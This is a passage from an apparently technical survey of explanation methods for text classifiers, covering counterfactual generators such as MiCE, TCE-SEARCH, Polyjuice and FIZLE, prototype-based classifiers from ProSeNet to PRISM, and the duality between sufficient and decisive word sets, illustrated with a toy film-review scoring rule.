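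Ge and colleagues describe a problem with tests that erase important words. Two texts might differ only in their last word, which is "good" in the positive one and "bad" in the negative one. Deleting that word makes the texts identical, so the classifier must give both the same label. The deletion therefore reverses one label and leaves the other unchanged, although the last word mattered equally in both.

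### Sampling altered copies and choosing the closest

Hase and Bansal's Decision Boundary method replaces words instead of deleting them. It makes 10,000 copies of a sentence by swapping words at random for similar ones, where similarity comes from GloVe, a set of word vectors. More similar words are more likely to appear. Only nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and prepositions can change, and the method avoids choosing a copy with more than five changed words if it can. Hase and Bansal then discard every copy that keeps the original label and, from the rest, select the one with the smallest value of:

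*d*(*x*, *x*′) = number of changed words + ‖*r*(*x*) − *r*(*x*′)‖²

The last term is the squared distance between the vectors *r* that the classifier uses to represent the two texts. It is so small that it only breaks ties between copies with the same number of changed words.

The reader also sees a path from the original to the chosen copy. At each step, the method makes the remaining edit that least changes the evidence margin, which is the classifier's score for the positive label minus its score for the negative label. If the path has more than four steps, the reader sees only the last four. Suppose the closest sampled copy of the example review were "A dull story, moving but slow". The path would first change "film" to "story", which leaves the total at 3, and then "good" to "dull", which lowers it to −2. A reader could then tell that the first edit was unnecessary.

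The method works with any classifier that gives scores, although its tie-breaker also needs the internal vectors. However, it can choose only among the copies it draws. If the best edit turned up once in 5,000 copies on average, a sample of 10,000 would miss it about 14% of the time. A larger edit is less likely to appear in a random sample without other changes. For "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", the method returned "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events". Three words differ, and "simple in link" makes little sense.

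### Masking influential words and refilling them

MiCE, a method from Ross and colleagues, finds the words that influence the classifier most and uses the language model T5 to rewrite them, rather than changing words at random. T5 was already trained to fill gaps in text, and MiCE trains it further for this task. In each training review, MiCE masks between 20% and 55% of the words, chosen for their influence on the classifier's score for that review's label. It measures influence by the gradient, which is how strongly the score responds to a small change in the word's vector. It then puts the label in front of the masked review and trains T5 to restore the missing words. T5 thereby learns to fill gaps differently depending on whether the label is "positive" or "negative".

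To explain a new review, MiCE proceeds as follows:

1. It masks some of the most influential words and puts the opposite label in front.
2. The editor fills the gaps in 15 different ways, and the classifier labels each result.
3. A binary search adjusts the share of masked words, between 0% and 55%, to find a share that is just large enough to change the label.
4. If no version has the opposite label, MiCE keeps the three that came closest and edits them again, for up to three rounds.

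Ross and colleagues tested this on 5,000 IMDB film reviews, with a classifier that was 95.9% accurate. MiCE reversed the label of every review. On average, the distance was 0.173, and the edited reviews were about as natural as the originals, with a ratio of 0.98.

The flip rate of 100% is less impressive than it looks, because the method makes so many attempts at each review that even an editor that doesn't know which label to aim for will produce a version that the classifier labels differently. When Ross and colleagues withheld the label from the editor, both in training and in use, the method still reversed 99.4% of the labels. The average distance rose to 0.369, so the training mainly made the edits smaller.

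A distance of 0.173 still means about 35 changed words in a 200-word review, and there is evidence that smaller edits often exist. Gardner and colleagues' experts had rewritten some IMDB reviews to reverse their meaning, and 76 of these rewrites also reversed the classifier's label. The experts' edits had an average distance of 0.149, compared with 0.179 for MiCE on the same reviews, although the experts weren't trying to change this classifier's label. Ross and colleagues concede that the search takes too much computation for them to find strictly minimal edits. Each round after the first runs the editor and the classifier 180 times each, and one edit took about 15 seconds on average.

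Some of the edits nevertheless revealed a flaw in the classifier. One enthusiastic review ended with the rating "7/10". MiCE changed this to "4/10" and left the praise alone, and the classifier labelled the result negative. To see whether this was typical, Ross and colleagues examined 902 edits with a distance of at most 0.05. They compared how often the edits removed or inserted each word with how common the word was in the reviews. Among edits from positive to negative, four of the five words with the highest removal rates were ratings such as "10/10" and "8/10". They concluded that the classifier may ignore the rest of a review that contains a rating. An expert rewriting the review's opinions would probably not have discovered this. MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that the experts had changed.

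Unlike Wachter and colleagues' proposal, MiCE needs the classifier's gradients, so it doesn't work for decision trees or for models that users can only reach through a paid service. Readers can still understand its explanations without knowing anything about the model's internals.

### Searching through candidate edits

Gilo and Markovitch's method, which they first released in 2022 and call TCE-SEARCH, needs only the classifier's probabilities. It treats the original review as a starting point and each edit as a step to a neighbouring text. The possible steps are:

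- deleting a word
- inserting a word, or replacing one, with the suggestions of a language model trained on texts with the target label
- replacing a word with one of the same part of speech that is unusually common in texts with the target label
- for sentiment, replacing a word with its opposite from a dictionary

A second language model filters out any text that scores as much less natural than the original, with a limit of 1.5 on the same kind of ratio that Ross and colleagues use to measure plausibility.

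The search always continues from the text *z* with the lowest value of:

(1 − *w*) · *d*(*x*, *z*) + *w* · max(0, (*t* − *p*)/*t*)

In this formula, *p* is the classifier's probability for the target label, *t* is the threshold that *p* must exceed, and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. The first part is the text's distance from the original, and the second is how far *p* is below *t*.

Suppose *t* is 0.5 and the original has six words. One candidate changes one word, for a distance of 0.17, and raises *p* to 0.3. Another changes three words, for a distance of 0.5, and raises *p* to 0.45. The search begins with *w* = 1, which ignores distance, so the candidate with three changes ranks first, with a value of 0.1 compared with 0.4. This quickly produces a text with the target label. The method then halves *w* and searches again. At *w* = 0.5, the candidate with one change ranks first, with a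 value of 0.28 compared with 0.30. The method repeats this until the user stops it, always keeping the closest counterfactual so far.

Before the first search, it also finds the training text with the target label that is closest to the original, to use as a fallback. This guarantees a valid counterfactual, though possibly one about a different film. The final answer may not be the closest one possible, because the estimate in the second part of the formula can be too high and steer the search away from the best route.

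Gilo and Markovitch compared their method, TCE-SEARCH, with MiCE on four collections of reviews and tweets, using the classifier from the MiCE experiments. TCE-SEARCH's counterfactuals were closer to the originals in both meaning and grammar on all four. The results were mixed when distance was measured by words changed. TCE-SEARCH's average distance was lower than MiCE's on film-review sentences (0.21 compared with 0.26) but much higher on Yelp reviews (0.56 compared with 0.27). MiCE clearly did better on Yelp by this measure, even though TCE-SEARCH was minimising the same distance that was being measured, as it was in every comparison. This is probably because the number of possible steps in TCE-SEARCH grows with the length of the text, while MiCE uses gradients to find the influential words immediately.

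### Generators that write without consulting the classifier

All four of these approaches run the classifier during the search and use its predictions to choose which text to return. *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) separates generating texts from choosing among them. Its generator, a GPT-2 model trained on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences, rewrites any sentence without using a classifier. The user can ask for one of eight kinds of change, such as a negation, an insertion or a different quantity, and can mark where the change should go. A filter removes edits to which GPT-2 assigns a much lower probability than it assigns to the original. Crowd workers judged 78% of *Polyjuice*'s edits to film-review sentences fluent.

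The argument for this separation is that a search for reversed labels discards useful evidence. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a classifier labels "It is great for kids" positive, but it also labels "It is scary for kids" and "It is great for no one" positive. Neither edit reverses the label, so neither is a counterfactual in the sense used here, and a search for reversed labels would miss the mistakes they reveal.

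However, Polyjuice depends on luck to find counterfactuals. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that the classifier only filters the edits after they are written, so if none of them reverses the label, there is nothing to select. *TIGTEC* (2023) adds that the generator has to learn from existing pairs of counterfactual sentences, which are not available for every classification task. In Gilo and Markovitch's tests on single film-review sentences, with a random forest as the classifier, Polyjuice's average distance was 0.56, compared with 0.09 for their own method, TCE-SEARCH. That comparison exaggerates Polyjuice's disadvantage, because Polyjuice had only ten attempts per sentence while TCE-SEARCH could make 2,000 calls to its language models, and because Gilo and Markovitch substituted the closest training sentence where Polyjuice failed.

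FIZLE, proposed by Bhattacharjee and colleagues in 2024, prompts a general-purpose language model to write counterfactuals, so it needs no special training pairs. In the simpler version, the user just asks for a counterfactual. In the guided version, the model first lists the important words and then edits as few of them as possible. Neither version runs the classifier, so the model's choice of words is a guess about which ones matter to the classifier.

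The scoring rule shows how such a guess can fail. Someone who wanted to make the example review negative might write "Not a good film, not moving but slow". The rule ignores "not", so the score stays at 3 and the label stays positive. "A poor film, moving but slow" scores 1, which is also positive. "A poor film, tedious and slow" scores −1 and reverses the label, but only because "good" and "moving" are gone. A generator that writes without using the classifier tends to reverse the label only when the classifier responds to a review's wording as a person would, but an explanation would be most useful when the classifier doesn't.

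### A comparison on film-review sentences

In 2024, McAleese and Keane compared five methods, each of which had to try to reverse a classifier's label on 1,000 sentences. The classifier was a BERT model fine-tuned on SST-2, a two-label version of the SST film-review sentences. Three of the methods were Polyjuice, which they set to produce negations, and the two versions of FIZLE, which they ran with GPT-4-Turbo. The other two, HotFlip and CLOSS, use the classifier's gradients. HotFlip, originally designed for adversarial attacks, replaces words with whatever changes the label most effectively. CLOSS first uses a language model to find plausible replacements, then picks the most effective of those. Neither of these two methods could change more than 30% of a sentence.

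| Method | Uses gradients | Flip rate | Similarity to original (higher is closer) | Perplexity (lower is more natural) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | yes | 0.63 | 0.86 | 653 |
| CLOSS | yes | 0.96 | 0.75 | 489 |
| Polyjuice | no | 0.35 | 0.53 | 139 |
| FIZLE, simple | no | 0.88 | 0.70 | 277 |
| FIZLE, guided | no | 0.85 | 0.72 | 312 |

CLOSS reversed the label most reliably, HotFlip stayed closest to the original, and Polyjuice wrote the most natural text. But Polyjuice's low perplexity should not count for much. McAleese and Keane attribute it to how little of the original sentence it keeps, since a generator that rewrites a sentence freely can choose more predictable words. Asking Polyjuice for negations may have lowered its flip rate if the classifier handles negation badly, though they didn't test this. The comparison left out MiCE and TCE-SEARCH.

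Surprisingly, GPT-4-Turbo reversed 85–88% of the labels without any access to the classifier. Much of this is probably due to the task, since most people know how to turn praise into criticism and an accurate sentiment classifier will usually change its label when they do. McAleese and Keane also tested the methods on QNLI, where a classifier predicts whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. There, FIZLE's flip rate fell to 42% for the simple version and 26% for the guided one, while CLOSS reached 99%. Newer language models may write better edits than GPT-4-Turbo did, but without running the classifier, their edits would still rely on guesses about its peculiarities.

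## Prototypes: explaining a label by the examples a text resembles

A prototype explanation shows the reader a different text that the review resembles, often a real review from the training data, and gives the resemblance as the reason for the label. Anchors and counterfactuals instead explain the label with altered copies of the review itself. *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming et al., 2019) compares prototype-based reasoning to that of a doctor who diagnoses a patient by recalling similar patients. Researchers usually build the comparison with prototypes into the classifier instead of adding it to a finished one.

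### Why build the comparison in

A prototype classifier labels a review by computing how similar it is to the classifier's prototypes. If the explanation gives a similarity of 0.69 to a stored review, the classifier used that number to compute the label. Cynthia Rudin's objection that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model therefore doesn't apply here.

The best-known classifier of this kind, described in *This Looks Like That* (Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues, 2019), labels images by comparing parts of a photograph with prototypes. *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory* (Hong, Baek and Wang, 2020) gives the example of a bird that the classifier labels a red-bellied woodpecker. The user can see that the red tint on the belly and head and the striped wings are typical of that species.

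When the comparison with prototypes is built into the classifier, users can also adjust the classifier by editing the prototypes. Ming and Qu let users add, rewrite or delete prototypes, then train the rest of the model further while keeping the users' prototypes fixed. Deleting a bad prototype can therefore change how the classifier labels texts, unlike deleting a word from a LIME explanation, which leaves the classifier unchanged.

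However, before a prototype classifier can compare two reviews, a neural network has to turn each into numbers, and this step is as hard to follow as in any other network. For this reason, Nareti, Kumar and colleagues (2025) call their own prototype classifier "semi-interpretable" in *ProtoSiTex*. Even when the comparison does produce the label, it may mislead the reader, as Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) found for image classifiers in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*.

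### From a text to a label

A typical prototype classifier has four parts:

1. The encoder *g* is a neural network that turns a text *x* into a vector *g*(*x*), a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. The space of these vectors is the latent space.
2. The prototypes *p*₁, …, *p*_K are vectors in the same space. The classifier usually learns them in training, along with the encoder.
3. The similarity function turns the distance between *g*(*x*) and a prototype into a score. A common choice is exp(−‖*g*(*x*) − *p*‖²), which is 1 if the two vectors are identical, 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.02 at a distance of 2.
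4. A final rule turns the similarities into a label. It may take the label of the most similar prototype or add up the evidence from several.

A learned vector is not a text, so nobody can read it. An earlier image classifier, which Oscar Li and colleagues published in 2018, solved this with a decoder, a second network that turns vectors back into inputs. Ming and Qu object that a decoder may not produce meaningful sentences and that training one takes a lot of computation. They use projection instead, which replaces each prototype with the vector of the closest training text:

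*p* ← the *g*(*x*) that minimises ‖*g*(*x*) − *p*‖ over all training texts *x*

After projection, every prototype is the vector of a real text, which the reader can see. Ming and Qu repeat the projection every four passes through the training data.

If the model were trained only for accuracy, the prototypes could end up far from any real text, and projection would then move them a long way. Ming and Qu therefore add terms to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. One term pulls each training text towards its nearest prototype, and another pulls each prototype towards its nearest training text. A third pushes prototypes apart if they are closer than a set distance. When they left out the third term, the model learned many near-duplicate prototypes.

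### Two prototypes for the scoring rule

The scoring rule can become a prototype classifier if we treat the total as a one-dimensional latent space. Let *g*(*x*) be the total of text *x*. The two prototypes are "A clever, warm comedy", which is positive with a total of 3, and "A dull comedy", which is negative with a total of −3. Each text gets the label of the nearer prototype, or the negative label if the two are equally near.

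"A good film, moving but slow" also has a total of 3. Its distance from the first prototype is 0, so the similarity is 1. Its distance from the second is 6, so the similarity is exp(−36), practically zero. The explanation would be that the review is positive because it resembles "A clever, warm comedy", although a reader may struggle to see the resemblance. The decision boundary lies at 0, halfway between the prototypes, so this classifier gives every text the same label as the original rule.

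Changing a prototype moves the boundary. If "A slow film", with a total of −1, replaced "A dull comedy", the halfway point would be 1. "A film, moving but slow" has a total of exactly 1, so its label would change from positive to negative.

Projection can change labels in the same way. Suppose training had left the positive prototype at 2.4, where there is no text. The boundary would then be at −0.3, and "An unforgettable masterpiece", with a total of 0, would be positive. Projecting the prototype onto "A clever, warm comedy" moves the boundary to 0 and changes the label to negative. A prototype classifier's accuracy should therefore be measured after projection, because the explanations describe the projected version.

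### Hase and Bansal's model

The film-review model that Hase and Bansal built works much like this example, but with 40 prototypes for each label and a trained encoder. Its score for class *c* is:

*f*(*x*)_c = max over *p* in P_c of exp(−‖*g*(*x*) − *p*‖²)

Here P_c is the set of prototypes for class c. The classifier assigns the label with the higher score. Hase and Bansal used the maximum rather than a sum to keep the explanations short, because a single prototype then determines the whole score.

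For the encoder, they took a recurrent network already trained on film reviews and removed its last layer. They found starting positions for the prototypes with k-means, an algorithm that sorts vectors into clusters and returns the centre of each. The loss has three terms:

- cross-entropy, the standard penalty for giving the correct label a low probability
- a separation term, which uses the distance between a review and the nearest prototype of the other class, to keep the two apart
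- a penalty on the weights that connect prototypes to the other class

The third term refers to a final layer of weights, which start at 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for the other. The formula for the class score doesn't include these weights, and Hase and Bansal don't explain how the formula and the layer are related. They also don't describe a projection step, although they show readers each prototype as a sentence. The centre of a cluster rarely matches any review's vector exactly, so the displayed sentence may only approximate the vector the model uses.

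Readers see the closest prototype and up to six important words. The method measures a word's importance by replacing its vector with zeros and recording how much the score falls. The model labelled one review in the study, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", as positive. The closest prototype was a sentence about a film that "isn't a great movie, but it's a perfectly acceptable widget", and the important words were "but" and "funny".

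These numbers measure how much each word contributes to the match with one prototype, which may not be the same as the word's effect on the label. In the scoring rule's version, leaving "good" out of the example review lowers the total to 1 and the similarity to "A clever, warm comedy" to 0.02, so the importance of "good" is 0.98. "Moving" has the same importance. Leaving out "slow" raises the total to 4, which is further from the prototype's total, so the similarity falls to 0.37. The importance of "slow" is therefore 0.63, which a reader could mistake for a sign of praise, although the word lowers the review's total by a point.

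The prototype model classified 80.64% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 80.93% for the ordinary network with the same encoder design. The difference is about six sentences in a test set of about 2,100. Comparing sentences with prototypes barely reduced accuracy here, but both models are recurrent networks from 2020, and the result may not hold for stronger classifiers.

### Adding up the evidence from several prototypes

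ProSeNet, the model from Ming and Qu, also compares whole reviews, but it adds up the similarities instead of taking the largest. Each prototype has a weight for each label, and the score for a label is the sum of similarity times weight. The weights can't be negative, so a prototype can support a label but never count directly against one. Ming and Qu give this explanation for "pizza is good but service is extremely slow":

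| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for negative | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| good food but worst service | 0.69 | 2.1 | 1.45 |
| service is really slow | 0.30 | 1.1 | 0.33 |

The negative score is 1.78. If no prototype supported the positive label, the model would convert this into a probability of about 86% that the review is negative.

When a classifier adds up a review's similarities to its prototypes, its label can differ from that of the closest prototype. Suppose a review has a similarity of 0.6 to one positive prototype and 0.4 to each of two negative ones, all with a weight of 1. Hase and Bansal's rule, which uses the closest prototype, would label the review positive, while ProSeNet, which uses the sum, would label it negative, by 0.8 to 0.6. A reader who saw only the closest prototype would expect ProSeNet to label the review positive, so an explanation of a label based on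 a sum has to list every prototype that contributes much to it.

Long prototypes may also contain words irrelevant to the match. ProSeNet can shorten them by deleting one word at a time and keeping the versions whose vectors stay closest to the prototype. On Yelp restaurant reviews, this cut the average prototype from 20.1 to 15.1 words without a significant change in accuracy.

ProSeNet classified 95.5% of these reviews correctly, compared with 95.6% for an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. It started with 100 prototypes, though accuracy barely improved beyond about 40. All of the reviews had fewer than 25 words, which makes them easier for both the model and the reader to compare with prototypes.

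### Matching sentences and phrases

A long review may praise the food, complain about the waiter and conclude that the meal was not worth the money. Hong and colleagues argue that a reader can't easily see why such a review resembles another mixed review. Their model, ProtoryNet, compares each sentence with the prototypes, keeps its similarity to the closest one and sets the other similarities to zero. An LSTM then processes the results in sentence order and produces the label. Keeping only one prototype per sentence lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

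After training, Hong and colleagues remove the prototypes that few sentences match and retrain the later layers. On Yelp, this reduced 200 prototypes to 15 with no loss of accuracy, so a user can read them all in a minute. Each prototype's sentiment score is the model's output when that prototype is the entire review. The scores range from 0.972 for "I love this place" to 0.011 for "I won't be going back".

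The explanation is a graph of these scores through the review, which Hong and colleagues call a trajectory. In one negative review, a customer says they used to love the place, then complains about the service and finally promises not to return. The trajectory starts at 0.972, drops to 0.011 in the second sentence and stays below 0.03.

However, the LSTM doesn't use these scores; it receives the similarities and combines them in a way the graph doesn't show. Hong and colleagues tested simpler models that do use the scores. Averaging the scores and applying a cut-off classified 80.2% of Yelp reviews and 60.2% of IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 92.3% and 83.6% for a decision tree and 96.2% and 91.4% for the full model. The decision tree was given only the first ten sentences of each review, which may explain some of the difference between it and the full model. Hong and colleagues conclude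 that sentence order matters and that the LSTM is necessary. But this also means that, after the comparison with the prototypes, a substantial part of the decision takes place in a network the reader can't inspect.

ProtoLens, the model in Wei and Zhu's *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification Through Prototype Learning* (2024), replaces the LSTM with logistic regression, which is a weighted sum, and matches prototypes with parts of sentences. For each prototype, it compares the prototype with the vectors of short runs of words throughout the review, estimates where the match is strongest and keeps the words around that point. In one positive film review, it matched "highly entertaining flick" to a prototype about entertaining films (similarity 0.71, weight 0.99) and "some great actors playing these characters" to a prototype about good acting (similarity 0.73, weight 0.93).

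During training, ProtoLens moves each prototype towards the average of the three most similar sentences from a list of representative ones, rather than projecting it onto a single text. The reader sees those three sentences. This gives a better idea of what they have in common, but the prototype vector used in the computation may not equal the vector of any of them.

The table gives the percentage of reviews each of these models labelled correctly. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT and has no prototypes. The ProtoLens figures come from Wei and Zhu, and the others from Hong and colleagues.

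| Model | What it compares with prototypes | IMDB | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | nothing | 93.1 | 94.0 | 96.7 |
| ProtoryNet, encoder trained further | sentences | 91.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
| ProtoLens | phrases | 90.3 | 93.7 | 96.2 |
| ProtoryNet, encoder fixed | sentences | 87.1 | 89.0 | 94.1 |
| ProSeNet | whole reviews | 86.3 | 87.5 | 93.2 |
| Word counts | nothing | 87.7 | 83.0 | 90.8 |

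Wei and Zhu report that ProtoLens beat every other model they tested, but they used figures for the weaker version of ProtoryNet, whose encoder stays fixed. ProtoLens does better than the stronger version on Amazon, equally well on Yelp and worse on IMDB. The only transformer without prototypes in their comparison reached just 84.6% on IMDB, less than a model based on word counts, so ProtoLens could beat it even if prototypes reduce accuracy. DistilBERT did better than all the prototype models on all three collections, though sometimes by less than a percentage point.

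ProSeNet's low ranking is partly due to the length of the reviews. On Yelp reviews of fewer than 25 words, ProSeNet classified 94.3% correctly, compared with 86.3% for ProtoryNet with a fixed encoder. On longer reviews, ProtoryNet was more accurate, with 94.9% correct compared with 93.1% for ProSeNet. Matching whole texts seems to work well as long as the texts are short.

### Prototypes in newer language models

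More recent work uses larger encoders and smaller pieces of text. ProtoSiTex, from Nareti and colleagues, splits reviews at commas and other punctuation and encodes each piece with a language model. It was designed for texts that need several labels, such as a hotel review that praises the view and complains about the staff. The model assigns each piece to its closest prototype, predicts labels for the prototypes and gives the review every label that at least one piece supports. Nareti and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier prototype models and roughly matched strong transformers and large language models on IMDB reviews and other texts.

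ProtoSiTex shows readers the training snippets closest to each prototype, along with a summary by Gemini 2.5 Pro of what they have in common. The summary is easier to read than a list of snippets, but it plays no part in the classification. If Gemini misdescribes what the snippets share, the explanation will be wrong even though the classifier did compare the text with the prototype.

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, build prototypes into a general language model called PRISM, which predicts text one token at a time. At each position, the model compares its internal vector *z* with all of its prototypes and keeps the few most similar. It then splits *z* into a weighted sum of those prototypes and a residual *r*, which is whatever the prototypes fail to capture. The scores for the next token are:

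W*z* = W*r* + Σ *a*_i W*p*_i

W is the matrix that turns vectors into token scores, and *a*_i is the similarity to prototype *i*, which is never negative. The sum shows exactly how much each prototype adds to the score of each possible token. If someone asked such a model for the sentiment of a review, the explanation would list the prototypes that raised the score of the word "positive". It would be a good explanation only if the prototypes, rather than the residual, supplied most of the score. Training penalises large residuals but does not rule them out.

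Ley and colleagues trained models with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters. Their average accuracy on standard tests was at most 2.5 percentage points lower than that of ordinary models of the same size, and some models scored higher. This suggests that prototypes can work in much larger networks than Hase and Bansal's, although 1.6 billion parameters is still small for a language model. PRISM also leaves out projection. Ley and colleagues argue that a vector in a language model represents a range of possible next words, so no single training example can stand for it. Instead, they treat each prototype as the centre of a group of similar contexts.

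*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) uses "prototype" to mean a learned vector rather than an example text. These vectors replace attention as the means of passing information between the words of a text, and some come to represent concepts that people can name, such as "woman". They may help researchers understand the model, but they don't show which known review a new one resembles.

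### Similar texts shown beside an unchanged classifier

A search program can also find similar examples for any finished classifier, even one without prototypes. It compares the classifier's internal vector for the new review with those of the training reviews and displays the closest. The classifier itself never made this comparison, although the result looks just like a prototype explanation. For example, the original scoring rule stores no reviews, but a search program could still display "A clever, warm comedy" beside the example review because both have a total of 3. Deleting the comedy from the search program's memory would change no labels, whereas replacing a prototype in the two-prototype version can move the boundary.

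Training data attribution looks for the training examples that made an output likely, whether or not they resemble the new text. Ley and colleagues note that the exact calculation is infeasible for large models and that the usual approximations can depend on details such as the order of the training data. Examples can also resemble a text without having influenced its label. Many reviews have similar totals under the scoring rule, for instance, but no review influenced its points, because nobody trained the rule.

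*Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025) presents ProtoSurE, which trains a sentence-level prototype classifier to reproduce a large language model's labels, then uses that classifier's comparisons with prototypes to explain them. Across four language models and four sets of texts, the classifier gave the same label as the language model 89.58% of the time on average. On hotel reviews, agreement ranged from about 91% to 99%, depending on the language model. Where the two disagree, the explanation supports a label that the language model didn't give. Even where they agree, the language model may have reached the label in another way, so Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations applies to ProtoSurE as much as to LIME.

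Hase and Bansal also used prototypes to explain a separate, ordinary network, in an explanation that combined them with LIME, anchors and counterfactuals. They copied the network's encoder into the prototype model and kept it fixed during training, so the prototypes reflect how the network represents reviews. But the network doesn't use the prototypes in its final step, and the two models can still give a review different labels.

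## Which altered reviews count as evidence

Anchors and counterfactuals take their evidence from altered copies of a review, and the choice of which alterations to allow can change the explanation of the same label. For "A good film, moving but slow", the anchor {moving} has a precision of 1 when the sampler only deletes words. That sampler never draws "A film moving but dull", because it can't turn "slow" into "dull". This text also contains "moving", but its total is 2 − 3 = −1, so the rule labels it negative.

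A sampler that fills gaps with a language model might produce a review containing "moving but dull", since "dull" fits naturally after "moving but". The precision of the anchor {moving} would then fall below 1, although the classifier hasn't changed. Counterfactuals also depend on which changes are permitted, since the example review needs either one replacement or two deletions to become negative. Both kinds of explanation describe the decision boundary only among the texts that the permitted changes can produce.

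### The same review under two kinds of change

The effect is easiest to see if we set probabilities aside and ask which changes could ever reverse the label. A sufficient set is a set of words that, if kept, fixes the label whatever permitted changes are made to the other words. An anchor with a precision of exactly 1 is a sufficient set for the copies that its sampler can draw. A decisive set is a set of words that can be altered in permitted ways to change the label, where altering only some of them would not be enough. A strictly minimal counterfactual changes the words in a decisive set.

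Suppose that only "good", "moving" and "slow" can change.

| Permitted change to each word | Smallest sufficient sets | Decisive sets |
|---|---|---|
| delete it | {good}, {moving} | {good, moving} |
| replace it with "dull" | {good, moving} | {good}, {moving} |

If words can only be deleted, "good" and "moving" are each an anchor, so an edit has to remove both to make the review negative. If words can instead be replaced with "dull", changing either "good" or "moving" gives a total of −2, so a sufficient set has to contain both. The entries in the two columns therefore swap, although the review and the classifier are the same. "Slow" appears in neither column because the review stays positive whether the word is deleted (total 4) or replaced (total 1).

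The limit to three words also matters. If "a", "film" and "but" could become "dull" too, changing any one of them would lower the total from 3 to 0 and make the review negative. The smallest sufficient set would then contain every word except "slow", so it would explain very little.

### Why the two lists determine each other

In *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that the list of smallest sufficient sets and the list of decisive sets can each be worked out from the other. They call the smallest sufficient sets abductive explanations and the decisive sets contrastive explanations, and they assume that each feature has a fixed list of possible values. For a review, these could be the words allowed at each position. A hitting set shares at least one member with every set in a collection. The smallest sufficient sets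 are the minimal hitting sets of the decisive sets, and vice versa.

Every decisive set shares at least one word with every sufficient set. Ignatiev and colleagues derive this from Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faults, but it can also be shown directly. If the two sets had no word in common, someone could change the label by altering the words in the decisive set while keeping the whole sufficient set, which a sufficient set is supposed to prevent.

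Conversely, any set of words that shares a word with every decisive set is sufficient. If it weren't, some permitted alteration of the other words would change the label. Those altered words would include a decisive set that shares no word with the original set, which contradicts the assumption.

In the table's first row, {good} and {moving} each share a word with {good, moving}. In the second row, only a set containing both words can share a word with both {good} and {moving}. It follows, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states, that a word belongs to some smallest sufficient set if and only if it belongs to some decisive set. That is why "slow" is missing from both columns.

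The argument works for any set of permitted changes, as long as both lists use the same set. In practice they often use different ones. The default anchor sampler in effect deletes words, while MiCE replaces them. A reader might therefore see the anchor {moving} next to the counterfactual "A dull film, moving but slow", which changes only "good". Both explanations are correct for their own permitted changes, but the reader might think one is wrong because the anchor doesn't include the changed word.

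The duality also helps with computation. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that finding the decisive sets and then a smallest hitting set is often faster than searching for a smallest sufficient set directly. The hitting-set step is still NP-hard, so it can take extremely long in the worst case, but modern solvers can often solve it.

### What replacing a word shows about that word

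"A good film, dull but slow" is negative, from which a reader could easily but wrongly conclude that the original review needed "moving" to be positive. Without that word, the review is "A good film, but slow", which is still positive, with a total of 1. Replacing "moving" with "dull" lowers the total by 5 points, 2 from losing "moving" and 3 from adding "dull". The counterfactual shows that the whole replacement reverses the label, but not how much each half contributed.

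Deleting a word separates the two effects here only because the scoring rule gives missing words no points. For a network that processes words in order, deletion also creates a new, possibly ungrammatical text, which may itself affect the network's output.

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, turn the two ideas into probabilities. Their measure of sufficiency is the probability that an altered input has the label, given that it has the feature. This has the same form as an anchor's precision. Their measure of necessity is the probability that an altered input has the feature, given that it has the label. Both depend on what they call the context, which is the distribution that the altered inputs come from. If "good", "moving" and "slow" each change with probability 1/2, the results for "moving" are:

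| Permitted change | Sufficiency of "moving" | Necessity of "moving" |
|---|---|---|
| delete the word | 4 of 4 = 1 | 4 of 6 = 0.67 |
| replace it with "dull" | 2 of 4 = 0.5 | 2 of 2 = 1 |

Under deletion, "moving" is fully sufficient but not necessary, since two of the six positive versions lack it. When words are replaced with "dull", only two versions stay positive and both contain "moving", so it is fully necessary but only half sufficient. A claim that a word is necessary therefore has to specify what would replace it. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) scores each word by averaging over many counterfactual texts, which makes the score less sensitive to one poor replacement, though it still depends on how the texts are generated.

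### How a fifth "very" disappears from an anchor

Anchors tolerate a few exceptions, so it also matters how often the sampler makes each change. Lopardo and colleagues consider a classifier that labels a restaurant review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor is {very, good}, as one would hope. But suppose that the customer writes "very" several times. The sampler treats each occurrence as a separate word and replaces it with probability 1/2. If the candidate anchor is {good}, the label changes only in copies where every "very" has gone:

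- With four occurrences, the probability is (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, so {good} has a precision of 0.9375.
- With five occurrences, it is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, so {good} has a precision of about 0.969.

The usual threshold is 0.95, which is a tolerance of 0.05. When "very" occurs four times, {good} falls below the threshold and the anchor has to include "very". When it occurs five times, {good} passes, and the method selects it because it is shorter. "Very" drops out of the anchor once it occurs more than log₂(1/ε) times, where ε is the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.01, that would happen at the seventh occurrence. Lopardo and colleagues ran the released code 100 times on each version of the review and found that "very" usually dropped out at the fifth occurrence, with some variation due to sampling.

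A reader who trusted the anchor {good} would expect "Food is good" to be positive, but the classifier labels it negative, so {good} isn't a sufficient set in the strict sense. The five occurrences of "very" form a decisive set, since deleting all of them changes the label, and {good} contains none of them. The method accepts {good} because the sampler seldom deletes all five.

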